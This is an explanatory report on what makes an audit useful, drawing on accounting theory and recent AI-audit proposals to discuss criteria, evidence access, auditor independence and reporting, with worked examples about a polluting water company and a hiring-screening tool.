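# What makes an audit useful: the conditions an audit regime must meet, and how they apply to AI

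## What an audit is and the information problem it answers

An audit is an independent examination of evidence about an organisation, a product or a claim. The auditor compares the evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In the most familiar kind of audit, an accounting firm examines a company's books each year and gives its opinion on whether the financial statements are fair. Auditors also examine workplace safety, food hygiene, pollution records and, more recently, AI systems and the companies that build them.

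The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the practice from Roman officials who examined spoken accounts, through medieval checks on people who handled money, to the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements. The Act responded to a new kind of company, owned by shareholders but run by professional managers. The managers spent the shareholders' money, and few shareholders could go through the ledgers themselves.

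An audit therefore has three parties. The auditor examines the conduct, systems or claims of an organisation, called the auditee. The third party is whoever relies on the report, such as shareholders, lenders, customers, a regulator or sometimes the public. Economists call the people who rely on the auditee principals and the auditee their agent. The agent acts and knows things about its actions that the principals need to know and cannot readily check. This gap is an information asymmetry. An audit closes only part of it, because shareholders still have not seen the books and must rely on the word of an auditor who has.

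### Hidden conduct and hidden quality

The asymmetry takes two forms. In moral hazard, the agent does something that the principal cannot see. Calisto Tanzi, the president of the Italian food group Parmalat, admitted after his arrest in 2003 that he had diverted €500 million to his family. He had also concealed large losses and most of the group's debt. An AI developer can be in a similar position on a smaller scale if it promises to test a model thoroughly before release, then drops some of the tests as the launch date approaches. Customers see only the released model, so they don't know that tests were dropped. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off too early.

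Adverse selection concerns quality that is already fixed when the parties meet. Suppose two companies apply for the same bank loan, one sound and one with debts missing from its accounts. The bank cannot tell them apart, so it offers both a rate based on their average risk. That rate is too high for the sound company, which may withdraw and leave the bank with only the riskier applicant. Brundage and colleagues expect the same in AI. Less cautious developers spend less on safety but can make similar claims, so they win business from responsible developers when buyers cannot tell the claims apart.

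An audit addresses hidden quality by distinguishing the sound from the unsound, but it addresses hidden conduct mostly by deterring it. Simunic and Stein (1986) point out in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that managers who expect a credible audit also expect to be able to conceal less, and so have less reason to misbehave. This makes the value of auditing hard to measure, since an auditor who finds few breaches may have deterred them or may have missed them.

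### Audit and its neighbours

People use "audit" loosely, especially in AI. Mökander reports widespread concern about the confusion. Without a shared meaning, nobody can easily check a company's claim that an outsider has audited its system.

Evaluation is the broadest of the terms related to auditing. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and reserve "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An evaluator might find that a model completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. That figure becomes evidence in an audit when an independent examiner compares it with a limit set by the developer or a regulator and reports whether the developer kept to it.

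An inspection is a direct look at a place or thing, usually at one moment and often by an official with a legal right to enter. A food inspector opens the refrigerator, whereas an auditor would also want to see the year's temperature records and ask how the staff produced them. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. The certifier usually bases it on an audit or a test, but many audits end in a report without a certificate. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

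The EU's AI Act combines several of these. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the Act's notified bodies, independent organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems against the law before anyone may sell them. A notified body's review of a developer's documents and tests is close to an audit, and its finding that the system conforms is a kind of certification. The member state that designates the body acts as an accreditor.

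An internal audit is carried out by an organisation's own staff. Verma and colleagues credit it with uses such as improving a product before release and catching legal problems early. Outsiders rarely find it convincing, partly because each organisation does it in its own way and partly because the results are seldom shared outside the organisation. Internal audit helps senior managers with their own information problem, since they cannot watch everyone who works for them, but a lender or a customer still has to take the company's word. Solving the outsider's problem requires an external audit, which is what "audit" means in the rest of this report unless otherwise specified.

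Social scientists also use the word "audit" for a kind of field experiment, the "audit study". In a well-known one from 2004, which Mökander recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed in the name at the top, and white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than black-sounding ones. In several published "algorithm audits", researchers similarly test a system from outside to reveal discrimination. These audits can expose a fault that the company would rather not discuss, but the researchers typically see only what any user sees, not the records behind the system.

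### Why an honest company pays for an audit

Even a company with nothing to hide has a use for an auditor, and Simunic and Stein explain why with an idea they call price protection. Investors and lenders know that some accounts are wrong but cannot tell which, so they protect themselves by offering everyone worse terms. If nobody has checked a company's accounts, a bank asks for more interest on a loan or refuses to lend.

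Suppose a company is worth 100 if its accounts are right and 60 if they are materially wrong, and buyers put the chance of wrong accounts at 30 per cent. A risk-neutral buyer will bid 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. An honest owner who knows the company is worth 100 would therefore lose 12 by selling at that price, and would benefit from buying an audit if the fee is less than the part of the 12 that the audit recovers. In Simunic and Stein's analysis, demand for a credible audit grows with the loss a false statement would cause and the probability readers assign to one beforehand. They also consider whether an audit works as insurance, since an injured investor can sue the auditor, but they doubt it because an auditor who exercised due diligence has a defence.

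The economists' argument depends on an audit's readers being able to change the price they offer or refuse to deal. Banks can do this, and so can a government department choosing an AI supplier. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain in procurement and insurance. But the victim of a cyberattack carried out with the help of an AI model usually has no contract with the developer, and so can do neither. The developer then has less reason to buy an audit than the public has to want one. Brundage and colleagues also warn that under voluntary schemes, responsible developers bear the cost while the public remains exposed to the companies that stay out. For harms of this kind, the economists' account explains why some developers would volunteer, but gives little reason to think that enough of them would.

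A company could also publish everything and let readers judge. For much ordinary information, this is cheaper than an audit and works well enough. It fails when the information is confidential or hard to interpret, and in AI it is often both. A full account of a developer's security arrangements would help thieves, and developers already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons. Test results are hard to interpret because their meaning depends on the exact conditions of the test, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has softened or held back a bad result. One audit could also spare a thousand customers from each paying an expert to do the same work.

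So the auditor sees more than the public does and publishes only part of it. This creates a second asymmetry, because the reader cannot watch the audit either. Simunic and Stein write that outside readers of financial audits do not know how hard the auditor looked, so they rely on the audit firm's name.

### Audit quality as a probability

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the standard account of what readers need from an auditor. It defines audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", which is broader but harder to apply.

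DeAngelo's version is useful because it separates two ways an audit can fail. At Parmalat, the audit firm Grant Thornton failed to discover the problem when it accepted a forged fax in the name of Bank of America as proof of assets worth billions of euros. An auditor who finds a shortfall in the accounts, argues with the client and then signs anyway has failed to report it. Outsiders can't tell these failures apart because both end in a clean report, but they need very different remedies.

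A small calculation shows what a clean report is worth. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real market. Let *p* be the share of auditees that are sound, and assume that sound auditees always get a clean report. Let *d* be the probability that the auditor discovers a breach where there is one, and *r* the probability that the auditor reports it after discovering it. An unsound auditee then gets caught with probability *dr* and slips through with probability 1 − *dr*. Clean reports go to all the sound auditees and to the unsound ones that slip through, so:

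P(sound given a clean report) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *dr*))

If there are 1,000 auditees and *p* = 0.7, *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9, then 700 auditees are sound and 300 are not. The auditor discovers and reports problems at 216 of the 300, and the other 84 get clean reports. Of the 784 clean reports in total, 700 are deserved, a share of 0.89. If *r* falls to 0.3 and the auditor's skill (*d*) stays the same, only 72 unsound auditees get a bad report and 228 get a clean one. The last column shows the same cases for the invented company described above.

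| Case | *d* | *r* | Chance that an auditee with a clean report is sound | What a buyer would bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | – | – | 0.70 | 88.0 |
| Auditor usually reports what it finds | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 95.7 |
| Auditor seldom reports what it finds | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 90.2 |

The reluctant auditor finds as many breaches as the candid one, but its clean report is worth 2.2 to an honest owner instead of 7.7. Because *d* and *r* multiply, a high value of one cannot make up for a value near zero in the other. An audit adds nothing if the investigator is skilled but never reports breaches, or is honest but has no means of finding them.

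The probability that an auditee with a clean report is sound also depends on the share of all auditees that are sound. If that share is only 30 per cent, the probability is no more than 0.60, even when the report comes from the better auditor.

Simunic and Stein give a Bayesian formula of the same form. Their formula has no false alarms because they assume that an auditor who sees signs of an error keeps sampling until the matter is clear. They also distinguish the credibility of the accounts (0.89 in the second row) from the credibility of the auditor, which they define as the power of the auditor's tests (*dr* here, or 0.72). Readers want to know how credible the accounts are, but an audit regime can directly improve only the credibility of the auditor.

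The words "as the market assesses it" in DeAngelo's definition make audit quality a matter of what readers believe, and readers can be wrong. If buyers think that *r* is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, they will bid 95.7 for companies that are worth 90.2 on average, and they may not find out until some of those companies fail.

Those who hire auditors may also want something besides the discovery and reporting of problems. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) examines how audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's audit, choose a firm. Committees gave about as much weight to how well the auditor communicates with management and the committee as to the accuracy of its opinions, and the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor who communicates well with the client may get errors corrected before the accounts are published, but good communication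 does not in itself benefit outside investors. Nineteen of the twenty committee members interviewed called audit quality in the market strong, but this is only mildly reassuring because committee members help choose the auditors.

### Power's objection

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in his 1994 pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* that auditing can produce the distrust it is meant to cure. People who must constantly show that they are trustworthy learn that nobody trusts them, and they put their effort into satisfying the check. Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental management, and Power did not think that proven results could explain this. He thought audit had also spread as an idea, because it offered an attractive way to control people from a distance.

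He added that auditors in a large organisation can seldom examine the work itself, so they examine the system that records and controls it, and that organisations build such systems in order to have something to show. Verma and colleagues quote his later description of audit as "an active process of making things auditable". In *The Audit Society* (1997) he called audit a ritual of verification, and Mökander reads him as saying that its primary function is to produce comfort. Mökander sees some good in this, because a regular and open procedure can help parties with competing interests trust each other. The comfort is good for the reader only if *d* and *r* are high enough to justify it.

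Power and the economists disagree less than they seem to about why audits exist. Simunic and Stein describe a market in which a doubtful buyer lowers the bid. A hospital ward has no such buyer, so their mechanism doesn't explain why governments wanted audits there. The main disagreement is about how an audit affects *p*. The economists think it leaves *p* unchanged or raises it through deterrence, while Power thinks it can lower *p* by eroding the professional habits that kept people honest when nobody was checking.

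Suppose, using the same illustrative numbers, that constant checking lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.6. A clean report from the candid auditor still raises the reader's probability to 0.84. One from the reluctant auditor raises it only to 0.66, which is lower than the 0.70 the reader would have had if audits had never been introduced. Power's objection is therefore strongest against weak audits. It also seems stronger for a hospital ward than for a frontier AI company, where commercial pressure gives outsiders reason to doubt even before an audit, though his warning about comfort applies to both.

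### What raises each number

The conditions for a useful audit affect different parts of the calculation. Criteria come first because they define what counts as a breach. Without definite criteria, *d* has no meaning, since two competent auditors could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether there was a breach to discover. Subject matter that leaves verifiable evidence, access to that evidence, and competent auditors under supervision all raise *d*. Independence mainly raises *r*, and the usual threat to independence is that the auditee picks and pays the auditor. Rules on what the auditor must publish, and to whom, also raise *r*.

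Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Does Size Still Matter?*, find much the same pairing in the older literature on audit quality, which links quality to independence and to the ability to identify and report errors. The two are not entirely separate, because an auditor who fears losing the client may avoid looking where problems are likely, which lowers *d* as well as *r*. Penalties and other consequences for the auditee affect *p*, because the prospect of an audit gives managers little reason to behave better if nothing happens after a bad report.

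## The conditions audit theorists set

In 1961, accounting scholars began to list the conditions an audit needs in order to work, and AI researchers have made their own lists since 2022. The accounting scholars wanted to explain an existing practice, but AI auditing barely exists, so the researchers designing it have to ask for things that a company's auditor takes for granted, such as a legal right to see the records.

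### What a company's auditor assumes

Mautz and Sharaf (1961), in *The philosophy of auditing*, proposed eight "tentative postulates" for the audit of financial statements. They used "postulate" to mean an assumption that nobody can verify directly but that an auditor needs in order to start reasoning. They warned, in an extract reproduced in the course notes *Robert K. Mautz*, that postulates must stay open to challenge as knowledge advances. For someone designing an audit regime, these assumptions serve as conditions. If one fails, the designer has to make it hold or find a way to do without it.

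The first postulate is that financial statements and data are verifiable. In *The Postulate Systems of Auditing in the Evolution of the American Thought*, Almeida (2015) treats this as the basis of almost the whole audit process, because the theory of evidence, the use of samples and the limits of the auditor's responsibility all follow from it.

The second postulate is that there is no necessary conflict of interest between the auditor and the management. The word "necessary" matters because the two authors, as Almeida reads them, set opportunism aside without declaring it impossible. Auditors rely on managers for documents and explanations, and could hardly finish an audit if they had to treat every answer as a possible lie. The third postulate goes further and assumes that the financial statements are free of collusion and other unusual irregularities. These two assumptions make an audit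 affordable, but they also leave it open to managers who set out to deceive, as Parmalat's did with the forged bank fax.

Three more postulates correspond to items on the later lists: that accepted accounting principles, consistently applied, give a fair picture of the company; that an auditor who is forming an opinion acts only as an auditor; and that the auditor's professional status brings corresponding obligations. Almeida connects the second of these with Enron and WorldCom, and blames many such scandals on selling audits together with other services.

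The last two postulates have held up least well. One is that a satisfactory system of internal control eliminates the probability of irregularities, and the other is that what held true of a company in the past will hold in the future unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Almeida thinks the list suited a stable and predictable business environment. Neither assumption appears in the longer list that Tom Lee, another accounting scholar, published in 1993. The second assumption would be especially risky in AI, where Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks as developers change their systems.

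Almeida also notices that none of the eight postulates explains why society should have audits at all. Mautz returned to part of this question a decade later in *Toward a Philosophy of Auditing* (1972), which asked to whom the auditor is responsible. For an answer, he looked to other professions, where a client chooses the professional, has some say in the scope of the work, pays for it and can end it. The public does none of these things for an auditor. Managers may do all of them, but with the company's money and on behalf of its owners, so Mautz concluded that the auditor's first duty is to the shareholders. Creditors and possible investors have weaker claims. The general public can expect at least that the auditor will not support or help to conceal illegal acts.

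Mautz's hard case was the American railway Penn Central, whose managers had unlawfully tried to set up an air transport system. The company's fines came to $70,000, probably too little to matter in its accounts. An auditor who had learned of the scheme would therefore have had little accounting reason to mention it, and a professional confidentiality rule against doing so. Mautz thought managers who break the law lose most of their claim to the auditor's loyalty. He thought the auditor might have to withdraw from the engagement but need not "hold a press conference".

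### Flint's seven conditions

David Flint, a Scottish accounting professor, put the missing question first in a 1988 book. *Philosophy of Auditing*, an undated blog post on audit theory, reproduces his seven postulates. They cover any kind of conduct or performance, as well as financial accounts. An imaginary water company can illustrate them. It discharges treated sewage into a river through 40 outfalls, and its permit limits the amount of pollutant in each litre.

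Flint's primary condition is a relationship of accountability. The water company must owe somebody an account of what it puts in the river. Porter (2008), in *The Role of the Tripartite Audit Function in Securing Corporate Accountability*, distinguishes accountability from answerability. Answerable people must explain their actions when someone with the right to ask does so. Accountable people also face a sanction if they fail in their duties and cannot give a satisfactory explanation. The sanction can range from lost popularity to prison.

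People disagree about who can demand such an account. In Porter's history, company managers before the 1920s answered mainly to investors. By the 1990s they also answered to employees, customers, suppliers, governments and the general public, because companies had gained power over all of them. The economist Milton Friedman rejected this wider accountability. He argued that directors work for the owners and should follow the owners' wishes within the law and ethical custom. In his view, people who live by the river could complain about a breach of the permit but could not demand more than the permit requires.

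The second condition is that the subject is too remote, too complex or too important for the company to show that it has done its duty without an audit. Residents cannot inspect pipes under the water, and few could interpret a chemical analysis even if the company published one.

Flint's third condition combines independent status with freedom from constraints on investigation and reporting. The auditor of the water company must be free to choose which outfalls to visit and to publish the sample results. Later authors usually treat independence, access and publication separately. Combining them makes it easier to see that an auditor with no financial tie to the company is still constrained if the company decides what the auditor may inspect.

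The fourth condition is that evidence can verify the subject matter, as meter readings and water samples can here. The fifth is that someone can set standards, and that an auditor can measure conduct and compare it with those standards. Flint adds that the comparison takes skill and judgement. The permit limit is a number, but the auditor still has to decide how much a three-week gap in the readings matters.

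The sixth condition is that the statements under audit must have a clear enough meaning for the auditor to say how much credibility the audit has given them. "We met the permit limit at 38 of 40 outfalls" is clear enough, but "we care for the river" is not. Finally, an audit must produce an economic or social benefit. Almeida's economic argument for this is that the conflicts that would arise without an audit cost more than the audit does.

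Lee's 1993 list has fourteen postulates and also covers only company accounts. Unlike Flint's seven, it includes the practical condition that the auditor can gather enough credible evidence in reasonable time and at reasonable cost. Lee also requires the auditor to have adequate training and experience, and Almeida credits him with recognising that independence is necessary but not sufficient.

### Whether to accept the job

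The international standard ISAE 3000 turns similar ideas into a decision that a practising accountant has to make before starting work. It governs assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information, so it can apply to a company's report on its emissions or its controls. The accountant must first establish that:

- the parties have suitable roles, including someone responsible for the subject matter and intended users who are distinct from the accountant
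- the subject matter is appropriate
- the criteria are suitable (the standard has five tests of this) and available to the intended users
- the accountant can expect to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion
- the conclusion will appear in a written report
- the engagement has a rational purpose

Rules on independence and the team's competence apply at the same stage. If a precondition is missing and the client will not fix it, the accountant must decline the work unless the law requires them to accept it. The rational purpose test gives the accountant grounds to question a request that leaves out what readers most need to know. For example, the imaginary water company could not expect the accountant to readily accept a request for assurance on its ten cleanest outfalls if it wanted to advertise the result as a report on the river.

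ISAE 3000 is stricter than a theory of auditing because the accountant has to apply it to a real client. But it works only if the accountant is willing to refuse a fee, and it doesn't require companies to ask for assurance.

### Four lists for AI

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and sorted the differences under five design features:

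1. how the system identifies targets and sets the scope and criteria of an audit
2. how independent the auditor is, including who selects and pays the auditor and whether auditors must rotate
3. what privileges the auditor has, such as access, legal immunity and protection from retaliation
4. what qualifications and standards of conduct auditors must meet
5. what the auditor, the auditee or others must do after the audit, such as publish the results

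All the systems in their survey gave auditors some way to reach confidential information, which outsiders who study AI products have struggled to get. Their paper also shows why scope belongs on the list, since better access does not help auditors find problems they aren't testing for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition systems, but it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. For years it missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

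Lam, Davidovic and colleagues belong to BABL AI, a company that audits algorithmic systems. Their 2024 paper, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, defines a "criterion audit" as an independent external evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or other normative framework. A system that fails any one of the criteria does not comply. The paper highlights four features: the criteria are standardised and public; the audit's purpose is to measure compliance or give assurance against the framework; the auditors have standardised training and accreditation; and at least some of the results are public. They developed the method partly for New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

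Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. They prefer auditors to check the evidence from the auditee's own tests rather than run the tests themselves, because running them would give the auditors less distance from the tests. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

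The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published a narrower standard, AEF-1, in 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, but meeting them does not make an evaluation an audit. The conditions cover the evaluator's access and independence and the transparency of the work.

The longest list is the eight design principles that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want auditors to cover four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security failures, and wider social effects such as addiction. They want audits to consider the whole company, because a model used only internally can cause harm. They also want auditors to state how much assurance each conclusion carries, on a proposed four-level scale. The other principles call for deep but secure access, continuous monitoring, independent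 experts, rigorous methods and clear reports.

Under continuous monitoring, auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major events such as a new release or a serious incident when they happen, and monitor fast-changing features automatically. They would list the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when one of them stopped being true. This nearly reverses the 1961 assumption that the past is a guide to the future.

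| | Mautz and Sharaf | Flint | ISAE 3000 | Raji and colleagues | Lam and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Accepted accounting principles | Standards can be set; comparing takes judgement | Suitable, and available to users | Defined scope and criteria | Public, verifiable, all to be met | Company claims and policies, regulation, best practice |
| Evidence and access | Data are verifiable | Evidence exists; freedom to investigate | Auditor expects to obtain it | Access, immunity, protection from retaliation | Formal access to the system | Deep, secure access; continuous monitoring |
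| Independence | No necessary conflict with managers; acts only as auditor | Independent status | Separate rule on acceptance | Selection, payment, rotation | No contract, or rigorous safeguards | Disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods, new ways to pay |
| Competence and accreditation | Obligations of professional status | Skill and judgement | Separate rule on acceptance | Qualifications, conduct rules, accreditation | Standard training, accreditation, ethics | Deep expertise; accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" |
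| Reporting and consequences | No postulate | Freedom to report; clear meaning; a benefit | Written report | Required action after the audit | A definite outcome, partly public | Public summary; full report to the board and sometimes to regulators |

Theorists in the same row can agree only loosely. Flint expects auditors to use judgement when comparing conduct with a standard, while Lam and colleagues want criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion. A hiring law that specifies a calculation can come close to providing such criteria, but a requirement for "adequate safeguards against misuse" cannot. Lam and colleagues also want the criteria to be public, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and want protection against companies gaming the criteria. An audit regime could satisfy both by publishing the standard and keeping the test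 questions secret, as examiners do.

### What the AI authors add and leave out

The conditions added for AI mostly make up for the lack of an established auditing profession. Porter points out that a company's external auditors have a statutory right to examine its detailed records and demand explanations. Accounting theorists could therefore concentrate on what the auditor does with the records. An outside assessor of an AI company often has only the access the company agreed to in a contract, so writers on AI audits have to list access as a condition, along with accreditation. They also add legal protection for auditors and duties to act on the results, which both help when the auditee has more power than the auditor.

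Writers on AI audits also expect less good faith from the auditee than Mautz and Sharaf, who assumed there was no materially significant deception. At the highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor could rule out such deception.

The AI lists do not separately include Flint's starting condition, a relationship of accountability. Raji and colleagues describe an audit as one part of a broader accountability process, but do not list such a relationship among their five features. In the criterion audit, a law or standard replaces it. Brundage and colleagues name many people who could use an audit, including investors, insurers, users and policymakers, but do not make it a condition that the developer is accountable to any of them.

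This omission matters much more when an audit is voluntary than when the law requires it, because a legislature that requires an audit has already decided that the company must give an account and to whom. By Mautz's test, the client is whoever chooses the auditor, influences the scope, pays and can end the engagement. In a voluntary audit, the AI developer may do all four, and it has no separate body of shareholders whose interest is the safety of strangers.

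Raji and colleagues give the example of a company that makes software for predictive or other algorithmic policing. Such a company naturally puts the needs of its police customers first, although the people whom the police watch may have different expectations. An auditor could apply the customers' criteria skillfully and honestly and still never examine anyone else's complaints. The question of who can demand an account therefore comes before the choice of criteria, and Flint was right to begin with it.

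### Removing one condition at a time

We can also use the water company to test which conditions are necessary, by supposing that its audit meets every condition except one.

Without a permit limit, no sample can count as a breach. If the company keeps no readings and the river washes the evidence away, no auditor can establish what happened last winter. The same is true if the company withholds its readings. An incompetent auditor misreads them, and an auditor who is afraid to lose the contract doesn't report what they show. A report that matters are "broadly satisfactory" tells residents almost nothing. In each case a clean report loses most of its value. The loss is usually a matter of degree, since access can be partial and independence can be weak.

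Only some conclusions require access. *Gender Shades* exposed racial and gender differences in commercial face recognition from outside the companies, without an auditor's access to the systems' inner workings. Raji and colleagues value such work highly but note that people don't usually call it an audit. An outsider can prove a breach with one polluted water sample, but supporting the claim that there was no breach requires the records for all 40 outfalls. Most companies pay an auditor to support that claim.

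Some of the conditions are not necessary in this sense. If nobody can impose consequences, the report on the river may still be true and informative, although the company has less reason to stop polluting. If residents could easily check the water themselves, the audit would waste money, but its conclusion would still be sound. An audit that failed Flint's condition of bringing a benefit could also reach a sound conclusion. When managers and the auditor have a real conflict, the auditor can take less on trust, so the work is slower and more expensive but still possible.

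How much an audit needs accountability depends on whom it serves. Investors can rely on a credible audit even if the company doesn't have to answer to anyone and bought the audit only to get a better price. People downstream, who have no dealings with the company, get at most information from an audit without accountability, and only if the company agrees to publish it.

None of these authors claims that the conditions are sufficient. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to achieve accountability for algorithms, and they warn that companies can ignore the results or use a good one to deflect criticism. For example, the face recognition company Clearview AI advertised complete accuracy across demographic groups, using a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. That figure had no bearing on the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected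 its images. Lam and colleagues likewise say that public disclosure is not a complete solution.

Financial auditing has a longer history of adding conditions. Porter describes how companies in many countries already published audited accounts when a series of unexpected failures in the 1970s showed that this was not enough. Regulators turned to audit committees to strengthen the external auditor. After more failures, from the 1990s, they added requirements for corporate governance and gave internal audit a larger role. In AI, the full list of conditions cannot yet be met for a more basic reason. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest levels of assurance neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

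## Criteria: standards that give a definite answer

A standard is auditable if different competent auditors, looking at the same evidence, would reach the same finding. "The system shall be fair" is not auditable because it leaves each auditor to decide which system to examine, what counts as fair, how much unfairness to tolerate and what evidence would prove fairness. An auditable standard states what to examine, how to measure it, what result is enough to pass and what evidence would show conformity.

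Suppose an employer uses software to choose which job applicants to interview. Over a year, 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool chooses 60 of the men and 40 of the women. An auditor who compares those rates may well call the tool unfair. A second auditor might find that the men and women it chose did equally well at interview, and call it fair. Neither has made a mistake, but each rewriting of the standard below leaves them less room to disagree.

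| Wording | What two auditors could still dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. The system shall be fair. | Almost everything, starting with what "the system" includes |
| 2. Version 4 of the screening tool, as the employer used it in 2026 to choose applicants for interview, shall treat men and women fairly. | What "fairly" means |
| 3. For that tool and year, the employer shall calculate each sex's selection rate (applicants chosen divided by applicants) and divide the lower rate by the higher. | Whether the result is good enough |
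| 4. The result shall be at least 0.80. | Whom to count, for example people who withdrew or did not state their sex |
| 5. The auditor shall calculate the result from the tool's full log, including applicants who withdrew. If more than 5 per cent of applicants have no recorded sex, or fewer than 100 of either sex applied, the auditor shall report that no conclusion is possible. | Little except whether the log is genuine |

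Under the third wording, both auditors would divide 20 per cent by 30 per cent and get 0.67, but one could still judge that acceptable. Under the fifth, both must report that the tool failed. The minimum of 100 applicants is needed because a few decisions can change the ratio a lot when groups are small. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied and the tool had chosen six men and four women, the ratio would also be 0.67, but choosing one more woman would have raised it to 0.83.

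The fifth and final wording leaves out most of what "fair" means. It covers only men and women and only the choice of whom to interview, and it drops the second auditor's question about how well the chosen applicants did. Under the first wording, each auditor would have decided privately what to cover, whereas the author of the fifth decides once and in public, where other people can object.

### The five tests in ISAE 3000

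The assurance standard ISAE 3000 has five tests of suitable criteria, which Lam and colleagues cite in their proposal for AI audits.

The first test is relevance, which means the result must help the intended readers decide something. A ratio of selection rates, for example, can help a regulator decide which employers to investigate. A rule that the employer must keep its fairness policy in a particular file format would also give a definite answer, but that answer would not help anyone make a decision.

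Criteria are complete if they include everything that could reasonably be expected to change the readers' decisions. The fifth wording is incomplete because a 60-year-old applicant learns nothing from it about age discrimination.

Reliability means that different practitioners in similar circumstances would measure the same thing in reasonably consistent ways. This test is the closest to the idea of an auditable standard, and the rules about withdrawals and missing records exist to satisfy it.

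Neutral criteria do not bias the result. If the employer had calculated 0.67 first and then written 0.65 into its standard, two auditors would still agree that the tool had passed, but their agreement would be worthless because the employer had chosen the standard to fit the result.

Understandability concerns how readers interpret the result. A result of 0.67 means that women's selection rate was two-thirds of men's, but some readers would take it to mean that a woman has a two-thirds chance of an interview.

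Meeting one test can make it harder to meet another. Adding race, age and disability would make the hiring standard more complete, but it would also divide the applicants into smaller groups with less stable ratios and produce a longer table that fewer applicants would understand. The tests also do not guarantee that a standard is strict, because a very low threshold could satisfy all five as long as readers understood how low it was.

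### Pass or fail, or a matter of degree

ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that writes audit criteria for AI, wants every criterion to have one of two answers, compliant or non-compliant. Its *Independent Audit of AI systems* includes this requirement in a scheme modelled on financial accounting, in which governments approve the criteria or the market adopts them, and independent bodies then certify against them. According to *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), ForHumanity told the agency in a comment on AI accountability that audits should come as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors can be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. Auditors who can be held liable need to know in advance what would count as a wrong answer.

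NTIA accepted that this is not always possible. Where no consensus standard exists, an auditor may have to weigh many factors. The agency's own list of audit questions includes whether the system has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree" and whether the company has adequate controls. Two experts may answer such questions differently. NTIA therefore thought it especially important for auditors to disclose the scope and method of this kind of audit.

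A pass-or-fail result also discards information. In the hiring example, a tool that chose 47 women would have a ratio of 0.78 and fail, while one that chose 48 would have a ratio of 0.80 and pass. A tool with a ratio of 0.99 would get the same certificate as the one at 0.80. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, ask whether an AI system should pass at 50 per cent, 80 per cent or 81 per cent, a question that auditing skill cannot settle.

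An outcome can be definite without being binary. Lam and colleagues point out that financial auditors choose between four types of opinion, each with a fixed meaning. One is a disclaimer, in which the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act have three possible outcomes, with "positive with comments" in the middle. Where a measure exists, the auditor can publish the figure next to the verdict. Giving a reasoned judgement is more honest than making up a threshold when there is no measure, though auditors are then likely to agree less often.

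### Standards for the organisation and standards for the product

The 0.80 rule is a performance standard, because it sets a result that the product must achieve. A management-system standard sets out how an organisation must run and check its work. The main international example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An organisation that follows it must have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibilities, review its own performance and correct what goes wrong. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it.

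Faveri and colleagues give the usual argument for this approach, that AI systems differ so much between industries and uses that a common performance standard may be impractical. For example, the same error limit would hardly suit both a hospital's scan-reading system and a bank's chatbot, but both organisations can make someone responsible for errors.

Management-system standards can be very auditable. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a risk assessment exists, who signed it and whether the annual review took place. But an applicant learns little from this. The imaginary employer could have an exemplary management system and still use a tool with a ratio of 0.67, as long as it had assessed the risk by its own method, decided to accept it and kept a record.

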